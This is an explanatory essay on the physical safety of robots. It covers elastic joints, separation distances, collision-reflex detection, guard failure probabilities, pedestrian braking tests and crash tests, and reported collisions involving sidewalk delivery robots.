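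Real joints have partly approached this limit. DLR built a variable stiffness joint with a large motor to move the link and a small one to adjust the springs. In kicking tests, Haddadin and colleagues drove the link at 490 degrees per second while the motor turned at 200, a ratio of 2.45. Wolf and Hirzinger, in *A New Variable Stiffness Design*, used the joint to throw a ball and reached 588 degrees per second from a motor speed of 216, a ratio of 2.72. They calculated that the ball would travel 6.5 metres, compared with 0.9 metres from a rigid joint, but their laboratory was too small to check the longer throw.

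Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, these links carried about 6 and 7.4 times the energy that they would have had at motor speed. The football study gives a formula for the top speed:

top speed of link = top speed of motor + √(2E/J)

In this formula E is the most energy that the spring can supply and J is the link's inertia. The kicking lever had an inertia of about 0.57 kg m², and the extra 290 degrees per second is 5.06 radians per second. The spring therefore supplied about

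½ × 0.57 × 5.06² ≈ 7.3 J

A slow motor physically limits the speed of the link in a rigid arm, but the limit is weaker in an elastic arm, where the link can move faster than the motor. If the motor could drive the arm's tip at no more than 250 millimetres per second, the limit for a Class I industrial robot, a link-to-motor speed ratio of 2.45 would let the tip reach about 610 millimetres per second. The peak force of a blow would rise in the same proportion. Normal movements may never come close to this, but a physical limit has to hold even when the controller sends the wrong commands.

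A designer can restore the bound by limiting the energy in the spring. For a simple spring under a torque τ, this is

E = τ² / 2k

Halving a spring's stiffness doubles the energy it stores at the same torque, so a softer spring isolates the motor better but can also release more energy into the link. A mechanical stop can limit how far the spring twists, but Wolf and Hirzinger warn that reaching the stop reconnects the motor directly to the link, with a jolt that can seriously damage the joint.

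Springs also complicate the usual safe state, because cutting the power doesn't unload them. The BioRob's motors turn backwards easily, so its springs can unwind and lose their energy through them. If the gears can't turn backwards or a brake locks them, the energy stays in the springs until the arm slips free.

Researchers later used the catapult effect on purpose, for jobs such as kicking a ball or hammering a nail. Grioli and colleagues describe maximising the energy of an impact as a kind of counterpart to the safety problem. They report that adjustable springs, which the Pisa group developed to make fast robots safe, can outperform fixed ones at this task by as much as 30 percent.

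### What the springs protect

The strongest evidence for joint springs shows that they protect the robot itself. In simulated kicks, Haddadin and colleagues found that softening the joint greatly reduced the force inside it but hardly changed the force between the foot and the ball. In real drop kicks, the elastic joint swung the foot more than twice as fast as the rigid one, yet the impact put only 10 newton-metres of torque through the elastic joint, compared with 85 through the rigid one. Such a shock can damage a rigid joint's gears, and no controller can prevent this because the shock is too large for the motor to counteract.

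Springs in the joints benefit people most when the links are light or the contact is slow. If someone leans on an elastic arm, it yields, and the controller can measure the force well from the twist of the springs. If the arm traps a hand, the force builds up more gradually, which gives a collision detector more time. But the final clamping force still depends on the motor's strength.

Commercial robots have used series elastic actuators for both purposes. Rethink Robotics put them in Baxter, a two-armed factory robot launched in 2012, and in its one-armed successor, Sawyer. The company's founder, Rodney Brooks, had earlier been a professor at MIT, where he led the building of Cog, a humanoid whose arms used some of the first such actuators. NASA chose them for its humanoid Valkyrie, partly to protect the robot and its surroundings in unexpected collisions. In July 2026, Electronics360 still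 recommended them to engineers as a way to avoid dangerous spikes of force near people. That advice is reasonable for a joint that would otherwise be rigid, but it overstates the benefit for a full-size arm that already flexes.

Some newer designs reduce the inertia directly. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid that weighs about 30 kilograms and whose motors move its joints by pulling on tendons. Like the BioRob's cables, tendons can make the outer part of a limb lighter. A lighter limb reduces the part of the initial impact that a joint spring can't soften, although light arms don't help if the whole robot falls on someone.

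Many walking robots use large, flat motors with very little gearing (quasi-direct drive). The motors in MIT's Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, have a gear ratio of 6, which multiplies the rotor's inertia by 36. A ratio of 100 would multiply it by 10,000. A low-geared motor needs a bigger rotor to produce the same torque, which offsets part of the reduction in inertia. Zinn and colleagues had dismissed motors without gears as too heavy and inefficient. If a robot can carry the extra motor weight, low gearing makes the motor less dangerous in a collision without adding a spring that can throw the arm.

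## Guards that sense danger and stop the machine

Low gearing and light limbs reduce the force of a robot's initial impact, but an arm that has to swing a car door can't be light or weak. People can work near such an arm only if something stops it before it reaches them or very soon after contact.

### One stop in milliseconds

In Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, a robot's safety function is a chain that runs from a sensor, through the logic that processes its signal, to a switch that controls the machine. A light curtain in front of a strong arm might sense, decide and act like this, in round figures chosen for illustration:

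| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | | A worker walks through the beams |
| 20 ms | Sense | The curtain registers the break and changes its output signal |
| 50 ms | Decide | The safety controller reads the signal and orders a stop |
| 500 ms | Act | The brakes bring the arm to a standstill |

Braking takes nine-tenths of the stopping time, so a faster sensor would hardly help. With the same braking force, halving the arm's speed would halve the braking time and cut the whole stop to 275 milliseconds.

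### Separation distance

The worker keeps walking while the arm brakes. The standard ISO 13855, which ISO (2024) recently revised, therefore requires a minimum distance between the guard and the area that the arm can reach. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) explains the current rule:

S = K × T + D + Z

K is the person's speed of approach and T is the total time the machine takes to stop. D is how far someone can reach past the edge of the detection zone before the sensor responds, and Z covers measurement errors and similar uncertainties. The standard assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the stop takes half a second, the person covers

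K × T = 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m

The reaching allowance, D, depends on the smallest object that the sensor can reliably detect. A sensor that detects objects 55 millimetres across will usually detect an arm by the time the elbow enters, so only the forearm and hand can get past it. A sensor that only detects objects at least 70 millimetres across may miss the arm entirely, so the designer has to allow for the arm's full length.

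DGUV calculates the distance for a camera system around a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds. For Z, it adds 50 millimetres for errors in locating the person to the size of the smallest detectable object. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a half-second stop.

| Smallest detectable object | Reaching allowance | Distance for a 0.3 s stop | Distance for a 0.5 s stop |
|---|---|---|---|
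| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm | 1,293 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm | 1,770 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm | 1,900 mm |

Improving the sensor from 70 to 55 millimetres saves nearly half a metre of floor, more than stopping the robot 0.2 seconds sooner.

DGUV's research institute tested the standard's walking speed by having 20 people do an assembly task beside a virtual robot, and the results supported it. But people sometimes run, and at 3 metres per second someone covers 1.5 metres in half a second, 0.7 metres more than the rule assumes. The allowance for a whole arm might cover the difference if the runner's arms aren't stretched out in front, but the allowance for a forearm wouldn't.

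A fixed distance suits an arm that stays inside a marked area. In another arrangement, speed and separation monitoring, sensors track people and the robot slows down as they come closer. The person and the robot may then be moving towards each other, so the calculation has to include both:

distance = w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/2a + C

Here w is the person's walking speed, v the robot's speed, t the time for sensing and deciding, a the robot's braking rate and C a safety margin. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) used a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres for a UR10e, a common industrial arm. An arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.15 seconds to react and 0.4 to brake. In that time the person walks 0.88 metres and the arm travels 0.35. With the margin,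 the arm has to start reacting by the time the person is 1.48 metres away. At 2 metres per second, the distance rises to 2.87 metres.

Keeping this distance can leave the robot getting very little done. Parma and colleagues simulated more than four hours of work using recorded human movements. With a standard speed limit that assumed people kept walking towards the robot, it averaged 15 percent of its planned speed and finished 41 laps of its route. It finished 994 laps with a controller that used the person's acceleration to predict how close the two would come, and that could steer the arm off its path.

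The gain is large, but the guard now depends on a good estimate of the person's acceleration, and an arm that leaves its path can hit something else. A second version of the controller kept the arm closer to its path and cut the average error by 63 percent.

### The DLR collision reflex

When a person and a robot share a workbench, the guard may not be able to act until they touch. In *Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues used the torque sensors in every joint of the DLR lightweight arm to detect contact anywhere along the arm without covering it in a sensitive skin.

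For a single joint, the principle is

inertia × acceleration = torque through the joint + torque from gravity + torque from outside

The arm measures the torque through the joint, and its controller can calculate the effect of gravity from the arm's pose. Any motion not caused by these must come from an outside force. Acceleration is difficult to measure cleanly, so the controller tracks the arm's momentum instead. It calculates how the momentum should be changing and treats any discrepancy as an outside push.

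The estimate, r, lags slightly behind the real outside torque, τ. If a steady push begins suddenly, then after a time t

r = τ(1 − e^(−t/T))

where T is a time constant that the engineers choose. A longer T smooths out sensor noise but delays detection.

The reflex starts when r passes a threshold in any joint. Haddadin and colleagues first set the threshold at 10 percent of the joint's maximum torque and later lowered it to 3 to 5 percent. If a blow produces 20 percent of the maximum torque, the estimate reaches a 10 percent threshold after 0.69T and a 5 percent threshold after 0.29T, so halving the threshold more than halves the delay. But if the threshold is too low, small errors in the model of the arm will trigger false alarms.

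These errors change slowly, whereas a blow is sudden, so filtering out slow changes allows a lower threshold. But the filter would also remove the signal of a slow squeeze, so the guard has to check the unfiltered estimate too.

Haddadin and colleagues compared several ways for the arm to react to contact. It could stop immediately, retreat, or go limp, with its motors supporting only its own weight so that a person could push it aside. In a variation on going limp, the software also made the arm feel lighter. For comparison, they tested the arm with no reaction.

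The researchers tested the reactions on a sliding weight and spring that imitated a human arm. Stopping and retreating worked fastest, and the robot moved only 10 to 12 millimetres. Going limp took up to 400 milliseconds to bring the force to zero but made contact gentler. The lighter feel added little. They recommended retreating first and then going limp.

They then drove the arm into a volunteer's chest at 0.7 metres per second. The program detected the contact after about 14 milliseconds and could change the motors' behaviour within another millisecond. The force stayed below about 75 newtons and fell to zero in less than 100 milliseconds. Without a reaction it would have exceeded 150 newtons, the limit in ISO 10218 at the time. That is still far below the 1,150 newtons or more that a chest can tolerate, so the blow would have been harmless even without the reaction.

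People also touch robots on purpose, so the team gave the arm milder responses. A light push slows it down, a firmer one sends it back along its path, and only an even harder push triggers the reflex. Haddadin, Parusel and colleagues report in *Safe Acting and Manipulation in Human Environments* that the robot maker KUKA included collision detection and reactions in its commercial version of the arm.

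### The first force peak

The reflex can't soften every blow. The table shows its effect on the first force peak in four tests.

| What the arm hit | Speed | Effect on the first peak |
|---|---|---|
| Rig imitating a human arm | 0.4 m/s | None; the peak passed in under 25 ms |
| Volunteer's outstretched arm | 1.5 m/s | None |
| Crash-test dummy's head | 2 m/s | None; the peak lasted 6 to 10 ms |
| Volunteer's chest | 0.7 m/s | Force limited to about 75 N |

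At speeds of 0.4 to 2 metres per second, the first peak in a collision with a head or an arm is over before the reflex can act, and there is little reason to expect better from a slower robot. In the model of two masses and a spring, the time to the peak depends on the masses and the stiffness of the contact, but not on the speed. Slowing the robot down therefore weakens the first peak without giving the reflex more time. It can even delay detection, because a weaker blow takes longer to reach the threshold.

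The head and the chest differ mostly in softness. With an effective mass of 4 kilograms for the robot's link and the ISO/TS 15066 values for a chest, the modeled peak comes at about 19 milliseconds, just after the 14 milliseconds the arm took to detect the contact. For the upper jaw, it comes at 7 milliseconds.

Better detection wouldn't solve this. In the dummy tests, Haddadin and colleagues also detected the collision almost immediately with an accelerometer at the point of impact and triggered the reaction directly from it. The injury scores were no lower than with no reaction, because the motors couldn't take the energy out of the arm quickly enough. The arm's speed and mass therefore still have to be low enough to keep the first blow within the contact limits.

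Padding helps even if it doesn't detect anything. If a soft cover reduces the stiffness of the contact to a quarter, the peak force in the model is halved and takes twice as long to reach.

### Clamping and the reflex

The reflex is much more useful when the robot traps someone, because the harm comes from continued pushing. In a test at 0.2 metres per second, the arm struck a dummy's head and bent its neck. The first peak was very short, but without the reflex the bending force kept rising. With the reflex on, the arm went limp and the force fell.

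A simple calculation shows how much time there can be. Suppose that the motors keep pressing a robot into a trapped hand at a steady 0.02 metres per second. ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so the force rises by

20 mm/s × 75 N/mm = 1,500 N/s

or 1.5 newtons per millisecond. A reflex that takes 20 milliseconds to act lets the force rise by 30 newtons, well within the 140 allowed for lasting contact. Without one, the force keeps growing until the motor can push no harder.

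The arm's pose affects detection as well as force. Suppose a joint can produce 100 newton-metres of torque and the reflex starts at 10 percent of this. When the contact force acts half a metre from the joint, 20 newtons is enough to trigger the reflex. In a nearly straight arm, where that distance might be 2 centimetres, the force has to reach 500 newtons. Unless another joint detects the contact sooner, the reflex will be late in the same poses where even a weak motor can press very hard.

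DLR's *Safe Robots (2007)* shows a robot arm passing through a straight pose while pressing on a clamped head. The forces could in theory break bones, but DLR reports that collision detection made injury much less likely. Lower detection thresholds would help further, as would keeping the arm away from straight poses near people.

Newer reflexes try to distinguish clamping from collision, because the two need different responses. *SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a parallel robot, in which several jointed legs connect motors on a fixed base to a moving platform. If one of these legs traps a hand where it bends, backing away as though from a collision might fold the leg further, so the robot opens that leg instead. It estimates force from the motor currents and joint positions, and neural networks classify the contact. In tests at up to 1.5 metres per second,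 the robot ended all 72 contacts within 25 to 275 milliseconds and kept the forces below the limits in ISO/TS 15066.

The results are good, and the method needs no new hardware. But the decision step now has to identify the kind of contact and where it happened, so the guard has more ways to select the wrong movement.

### Probability of failure on demand

A guard can break without anyone noticing. If a light curtain's output sticks on "clear", the robot runs normally, and the fault shows only when someone tests the curtain or walks through it. Engineers call each occasion when a guard is needed a demand, and the chance that the guard won't work then is its probability of failure on demand.

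Suppose that hidden failures of this kind occur at a rate of λ per hour, and that a technician tests the guard every T hours and repairs any fault. Shortly after a test, the guard almost certainly works. After t hours, the chance that it has failed is about λt, as long as this is small. The chance rises steadily from zero to λT, so the average is half the final value:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

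With one failure per million hours and a test every year, or 8,760 hours, this is

0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

The guard would fail on about one demand in 230.

The rate λ covers the whole chain, so the designer has to add up the failure rates of the sensor, the controller and the brakes. A poor brake keeps the total high even if the sensor is excellent. Failures that stop the machine don't count, because they interrupt production without exposing anyone to danger. If the guard also checks itself, finds nine out of ten hidden faults immediately and stops the machine when it does, the average falls to 0.00044.

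This formula suits a guard that is rarely needed, such as an emergency valve. If people walk through a light curtain several times a day, the next person through will discover a fault before the yearly test. The number of failures per hour then matters more than the average over a year. Memmesheimer and colleagues explain that the two main grading systems for safety functions, performance levels and safety integrity levels, are based on how often dangerous failures occur.

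The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 generally allows a powerful robot's safety functions to use a single channel if they have fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours. A guard running continuously at that limit would fail dangerously about once in 260 years. That is excellent for one robot, but a company running a thousand of them continuously should expect about four such failures a year.

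### Common-cause failure

The obvious improvement is to add a second light curtain, with its own controller and brake, so that either can stop the robot. If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed after t hours is (λt)². Its average over the year is

(λT)² / 3 = 0.00876² / 3 ≈ 0.00003

This is slightly more than the square of 0.0044, because both channels are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

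However, two channels often share a weakness. A power surge may damage both, or a technician may make the same wiring mistake twice. At Bhopal, poor maintenance and reduced staffing disabled several protections at once. Engineers call these common-cause failures and often represent them by the fraction of failures that affect both channels, β. The average is then roughly

βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)² / 3

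If a tenth of the failures strike both channels, this gives

0.00044 + 0.00002 ≈ 0.0005

The second channel still makes the guard almost ten times as reliable, but the result is nearly 18 times worse than it would be if the channels were independent. About 95 percent of the remaining risk comes from shared failures, so a third identical channel subject to the same failures would hardly reduce that risk.

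Different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together. Parma and colleagues, for example, used a separate radar and camera unit to check the positions reported by their main camera. More frequent testing may be cheaper. A single channel tested every month has an average probability of failure of about 0.0004, slightly better than the pair tested once a year, but someone has to carry out the monthly tests properly.

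### Broken guards and blind guards

All of these figures concern equipment that stops working. A guard in perfect order can also fail because its sensor or software was never able to recognise the danger, and repairing it won't help.

Automatic emergency braking in cars is a well-documented example. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. The cars drove at 25 miles per hour towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in different clothes. The next table shows the average reduction in speed, taken from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), with low beams and the lighting that the US government recommends for crossings.

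| Car | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Road workers wear reflective strips on their limbs so that drivers recognise a moving person. The Honda and the Mazda didn't slow down for a dummy wearing them, at any level of lighting. IIHS doesn't know why, though Kidd thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors.

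The Honda and the Mazda could brake for a dummy in other clothing, so their brakes and sensors hadn't broken. A routine test might not have found the problem, because the dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. A second copy of the same system would probably have missed the same person, so almost all failures of this kind are common-cause failures. A different design can avoid the problem. The Subaru hit the dummy only once in all the tests, after slowing by more than 80 percent.

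Even occasional failures to recognise a person can limit the benefit of a second channel. If a guard can't recognise one person in a hundred, its total chance of failing on a demand is about 0.014 with one channel and about 0.010 with two identical channels. The second channel removes almost all of the risk from breakdowns, but it can't recognise the people the first channel misses.

Engineers can estimate how often a relay sticks from records of many similar relays. To estimate how often the guard is blind to a person, they have to test it on a wide range of people and conditions. If it detects everyone in n independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 3/n of similar cases. They would need nearly 700 trials without a miss to support a figure of 0.0044, and would still learn nothing about reflective strips unless some of the people wore them.

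Standards include tests for known blind spots. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe a standard for industrial scanners that requires them to detect black, white and reflective test objects. But most such standards assume healthy adults with safety training. For a litter-collecting robot in a park, the team therefore made test objects to represent a five-year-old standing and squatting, and a shiny metal pipe to represent the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera missed the pipe, and a robot that knocks over a grill can scatter hot embers.

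A gap in coverage can leave a person undetected, just as a blind sensor can. A three-dimensional detection zone usually stops short of the floor, because the floor might otherwise trigger the system. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed a gap of up to 300 millimetres. DGUV asked 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or older to crawl under a zone at that height, and 41 succeeded. At 200 millimetres, only one did. The current edition sets 200 millimetres as the normal maximum but still permits 300 if a risk assessment supports it.

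Pagliarani and colleagues add that active protection can fail because it predicts a person's movement wrongly or receives its information too late. Breakdown rates don't include these failures either.

### Speed and strength that only guards permit

Despite these weaknesses, some machines would be useless without guards. Under the ISO/TS 15066 limit for a brief blow to the lower leg, a 1.5-tonne car could travel at only about 0.13 metres per second, or half a kilometre per hour. A car fast enough to be useful can kill a pedestrian, so it needs a driver or a guard to prevent that.

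An imperfect guard can still be worth having. IIHS found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces crashes with them by 27 percent overall. The effect is negligible on dark roads, a serious weakness because most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. However, manufacturers can improve a guard without making the car slower or lighter. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in night tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, such systems avoided none of the collisions in 2019 and 60 percent in 2025. High-visibility clothing still had mixed effects, improving avoidance in some cases and completely preventing detection in others.

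Factories benefit in a similar way. Without sensors to identify what it might hit, a Panda arm can move at only 0.15 metres per second in case it strikes a face. With the reaction time and braking in Parma and colleagues' study, an arm could move at 2 metres per second whenever the nearest person was at least 2.87 metres away. It could also carry a load or a sharp tool that would be unacceptable in any contact with a person, provided it stopped in time.

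## Small, slow delivery robots

Many delivery robots are small and slow so that a collision should do little harm even if every sensor has failed. A factory can keep people nearly three metres away from a fast robot arm, but a delivery robot has to share the pavement with children, cyclists and wheelchair users, and sooner or later it will bump into one of them. Some newer models are much heavier and faster, and some American states allow them on pavements.

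### Weight, speed and energy

Starship Technologies runs about 2,700 delivery robots in 270 locations, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. The figures commonly quoted for a Starship robot are 44 pounds and 3.7 miles per hour, or 20 kilograms at a brisk walk of 1.65 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is

E = ½ × 20 × 1.65² ≈ 27 J

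In September 2025 the delivery company DoorDash announced a very different robot, called Dot. Klebanov (2025), in *Meet Dot*, gives its weight as 350 pounds and its top speed as 20 miles per hour:

E = ½ × 159 × 8.94² ≈ 6,350 J

Dot has more than 200 times as much kinetic energy as the Starship robot. Its greater weight accounts for a factor of 8 and its greater speed for a factor of 29.

The table also includes a robot made by Avride, which weighs up to 55 pounds and travels at up to 5 miles per hour, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. The last row uses round figures of one tonne and 25 miles per hour for a small driverless van like those Nuro developed. The braking distances assume a constant deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and exclude reaction time.

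| Machine | Weight | Top speed | Kinetic energy | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | 20 kg | 1.65 m/s | 27 J | 0.3 m |
| Avride | 25 kg | 2.2 m/s | 62 J | 0.6 m |
| DoorDash Dot | 159 kg | 8.9 m/s | 6,350 J | 10 m |
| Small driverless van | 1,000 kg | 11.2 m/s | 62,000 J | 16 m |

The two small robots can stop within a single step, and if they don't, their low weight and speed still limit the force of a collision. At full speed, Dot has to detect a person more than 10 metres away. *DoorDash unveils Dot, its first commercial autonomous delivery robot* (Wessling, 2025) lists eight external cameras, four radar units and three lidars, which measure distance with laser light. People near Dot depend mainly on these sensors for their safety, as they would near a driverless van.

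DoorDash argues for Dot on the grounds that nobody needs a full-sized car to deliver a tube of toothpaste. A 1.5-tonne car at 20 miles per hour carries about 60,000 joules of kinetic energy, nine times as much as Dot, so replacing cars with Dots would make road collisions inherently less dangerous. But Dot also travels on pavements, where it replaces people on foot or much smaller robots.

### The crash tests of 2022

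Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, assessed the injuries a robot of roughly this size could cause in a collision. They used Qolo, a powered device that carries people who can't use their legs. Qolo weighed 60 kilograms empty, similar to some commercial delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kilograms with an adult dummy on board.

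At a car-crash testing centre in Biel, Switzerland, researchers used a rail system to drive Qolo across a concrete floor into one of two other dummies. One represented a child of three to five, about a metre tall and weighing 15 kilograms, and the other an average man, 1.8 metres tall and weighing 81.5 kilograms. Qolo hit them with a flat nylon plate set at the height of the head, chest or shin. The researchers ran 14 collisions with the child dummy and five with the adult dummy's lower legs.

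The speeds were about 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 metres per second. The highest is a closing speed, which adds the speeds of both parties, as when a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second meets an adult walking towards it at 1.6.

| Injury | Robot | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, serious | 133 kg | No sign | No sign | 14% |
| Child's neck, serious | 133 kg | No sign | No sign | 20% |
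| Child's chest, serious | 60 kg | No significant risk | No significant risk | 32% |
| Child's chest, serious | 133 kg | No significant risk | No significant risk | 51% |
| Adult's shin, fracture | 133 kg | 8% | 15% | 33% |

The child's Head Injury Criterion was 10 at the lowest speed, 44 at 1.5 metres per second and 549 at 3.1 metres per second. Doubling the speed therefore raised the score about twelvefold, to above the 500 that the researchers treat as the acceptable limit. This is unusually severe for a robot, since most robot arms score far below any such limit.

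The percentages for children are rough. Data on injured children are scarce, so Paez-Granados and Billard scaled adult injury curves down to a child's body, using deliberately cautious assumptions. They also had only one size of child dummy. The difference between the two higher speeds is more trustworthy than any single figure, because the chest and head measurements changed so much between them.

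According to the paper's summary, keeping the closing speed below 1.5 metres per second can reduce injury risks to under 5 percent. This matches the results for serious injuries to the child's head and chest, but not for the adult's shin, which had a 15 percent risk of fracture at 1.5 metres per second and 8 percent even at 1.0. Women over 70 have 1.89 times the risk of a fracture by the paper's estimate, which would raise the 15 percent to about 28 percent. A broken shin is less serious than a crushed chest on the scale that car-safety engineers use, but it could leave a woman of 80 unable to live alone.

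### Robot mass and a child's head

Paez-Granados and Billard fitted a collision model to their head-impact results and used it to try untested masses and materials. In the model, the mass of a robot heavier than 20 kilograms made little difference to a child's head injuries, and the risk fell substantially only when the robot weighed less than 10 kilograms.

Making the robot heavier than 20 kilograms adds little to the blow, for the same reason as when a robot arm strikes a hand. The dummy's head weighed 2.7 kilograms, and a 20-kilogram robot already brings the reduced mass to 88 percent of that.

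Mass matters more when a robot pushes a whole person. The table compares the two effects. The last column assumes that the robot hits an 81.5-kilogram adult at 1.5 metres per second and that the two then move together, with their total momentum unchanged. It excludes the grip of the person's feet on the ground.

| Robot's mass | Reduced mass with a child's head | Speed at which it pushes an adult |
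|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 1.75 kg | 0.09 m/s |
| 10 kg | 2.13 kg | 0.16 m/s |
| 20 kg | 2.38 kg | 0.30 m/s |
| 60 kg | 2.58 kg | 0.64 m/s |
| 133 kg | 2.65 kg | 0.93 m/s |

Increasing the robot's mass from 20 to 133 kilograms raises the reduced mass by only 11 percent but triples the speed of the push. An adult can probably absorb the push from the 20-kilogram robot with a small step, while the 133-kilogram robot would push the same person along at a slow walking pace.

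The chest tests also suggest that mass still matters, so the head results alone are not enough to defend a 200-kilogram robot. At 3.1 metres per second, the two robots produced almost the same peak force, 1,260 newtons for the lighter and 1,270 for the heavier. But the heavier one compressed the child's chest by 27.6 millimetres instead of 23.4, and the estimated risk of serious injury rose from 32 to 51 percent.

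### Soft covers and a speed limit

Nylon is hard, and the researchers used their model to test other materials on a 120-kilogram robot. Carbon fibre, which is stiffer than nylon, raised the injury level by 15 percent. Polyethylene, a softer plastic, reduced it by 29 percent. EPDM rubber reduced the head's peak acceleration by up to 82 percent and the Head Injury Criterion by up to 93 percent.

A 93 percent reduction would bring the score of 549 down to about 38, slightly better than hitting the child with nylon at half the speed. This is probably too optimistic. The researchers tested only nylon, and they also say that switching from nylon to rubber-like materials reduces peak acceleration by up to a factor of two, a much smaller benefit. A thin cover would also stop helping once the head had squashed it flat, but a thick rubber front is still a cheap passive safeguard.

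Paez-Granados and Billard found speed limits even more effective. In their model, the risk of a skull fracture in a child aged 3 to 12 reaches 5 percent at a closing speed of 1.41 metres per second. But a robot controls only its own speed, and a child who runs into a parked robot at 1.5 metres per second already exceeds that closing speed. The model predicts concussion in small children even when the robot moves at 0.15 metres per second, apparently because it assumes that the child is moving too.

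At its usual top speed, a Starship robot would slightly exceed 1.5 metres per second in a collision even with someone standing still, and Avride's robot would exceed it by half. Engineers could make either robot slow down near people, but this again needs sensors. The researchers go further and suggest that robots recognise children and old people and treat them more carefully. This would allow faster travel elsewhere, but the protection would depend on guessing people's ages correctly, and the robots' cameras would have to classify everyone they pass.

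### Injury from the fall

Even a low-speed collision can cause serious injury if the person falls over. In 7 of the child dummy's 14 trials, its head hit the ground hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not. The same happened in one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell. Paez-Granados and Billard also report serious head injuries in 70 percent of cases at low speed and 66 percent at high speed. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the counts, but they support the researchers' finding that a slower robot didn't make the fall safer.

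Gravity explains this. A head that drops one metre reaches

v = √(2 × 9.81 × 1) ≈ 4.4 m/s

which is faster than Qolo moved in any of the tests. A child's 2.7-kilogram head gains about 26 joules on the way down, nearly as much as the entire Starship robot carries at full speed, and concrete is harder than nylon. The robot only has to start the fall. When the dummy happened to fold up and land on its shoulders first, which it did in 18 percent of cases, its head escaped serious injury.

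Because dummies can't take a step to recover their balance, the tests measured how bad a fall would be but gave little evidence of how often a robot would cause one. A healthy adult who sees the robot coming may just stumble, but a 75-year-old facing away from it is much more likely to fall. Making the robot push less hard is one of the few ways its designer can reduce this risk. Low mass and low speed both reduce the push, though they don't soften the landing.

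### Collisions in public

A lawsuit in Arizona concerns a fall of this kind. In autumn 2023, a Starship robot collided with Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. According to the police report cited in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, the robot abruptly changed direction and knocked her down. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that the officer recorded a cut on her arm, and that the robot drove away and then reversed a second time.

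Perez alleges in her lawsuit that the robot backed into her as she walked behind it, and that the fall fractured her spine and left her with a lifelong impairment. According to the suit, doctors diagnosed the fracture later, so a court may have to decide whether the fall caused it. Starship gave video from the robot to the police, which should at least show how the two collided.

Cyclist Conor Shannon broke his collarbone and suffered a concussion in a crash in Jersey City, New Jersey, on 22 October 2025. He says that an Avride robot darted into his bicycle lane and that he flew over the handlebars. A witness told News 12 that the robot pulled into the street directly into his path. The Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* reported in May 2026 that he planned to sue Avride and Uber, which uses the robots for food deliveries. Avride, whose website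 had described collisions with people as "out of the question", confirmed an incident involving a cyclist but wouldn't discuss it. Who was at fault is unresolved.

The robot's low energy did little to protect Shannon. If he and his bicycle weighed 85 kilograms and were moving at 6 metres per second, they carried about 1,500 joules, some 25 times as much as the robot at full speed, so almost all the energy in the crash would have been his own. In Austin, Texas, another cyclist alleges that an Avride robot negligently crossed into his path, according to Hoodline's *Austin cyclist sues Avride Inc over collision with autonomous robot* (2025).

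A delivery robot can cause injuries that its low weight does nothing to prevent. The clearest example is a bus crash in Tallinn, Estonia, on 26 October 2026. A Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it. The braking made standing passengers fall, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The bus still hit the robot, which was able to drive away.

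*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Starship's head of operations blamed the lighting at the junction, pointing to bright advertising boards and traffic lights. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* adds that Starship said the pedestrian and vehicle signals were confusingly aligned, and that it routed its robots around the junction while it investigated. If Starship is right, nothing on the robot had broken, but its protective layer did not detect the red light. The bus operator alleges that the robot left the scene. Starship disputes this, saying its data show that the robot waited beside the road for several minutes.

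In Philadelphia in May 2026, an Avride robot also entered a crossing against a stop signal and collided with a truck, damaging one of its own wheels. Robots have smashed glass panels in bus shelters in Chicago and Valence, without hurting anyone, according to OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026). GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) explains that clean glass is harder for sensors to detect than dirty glass.

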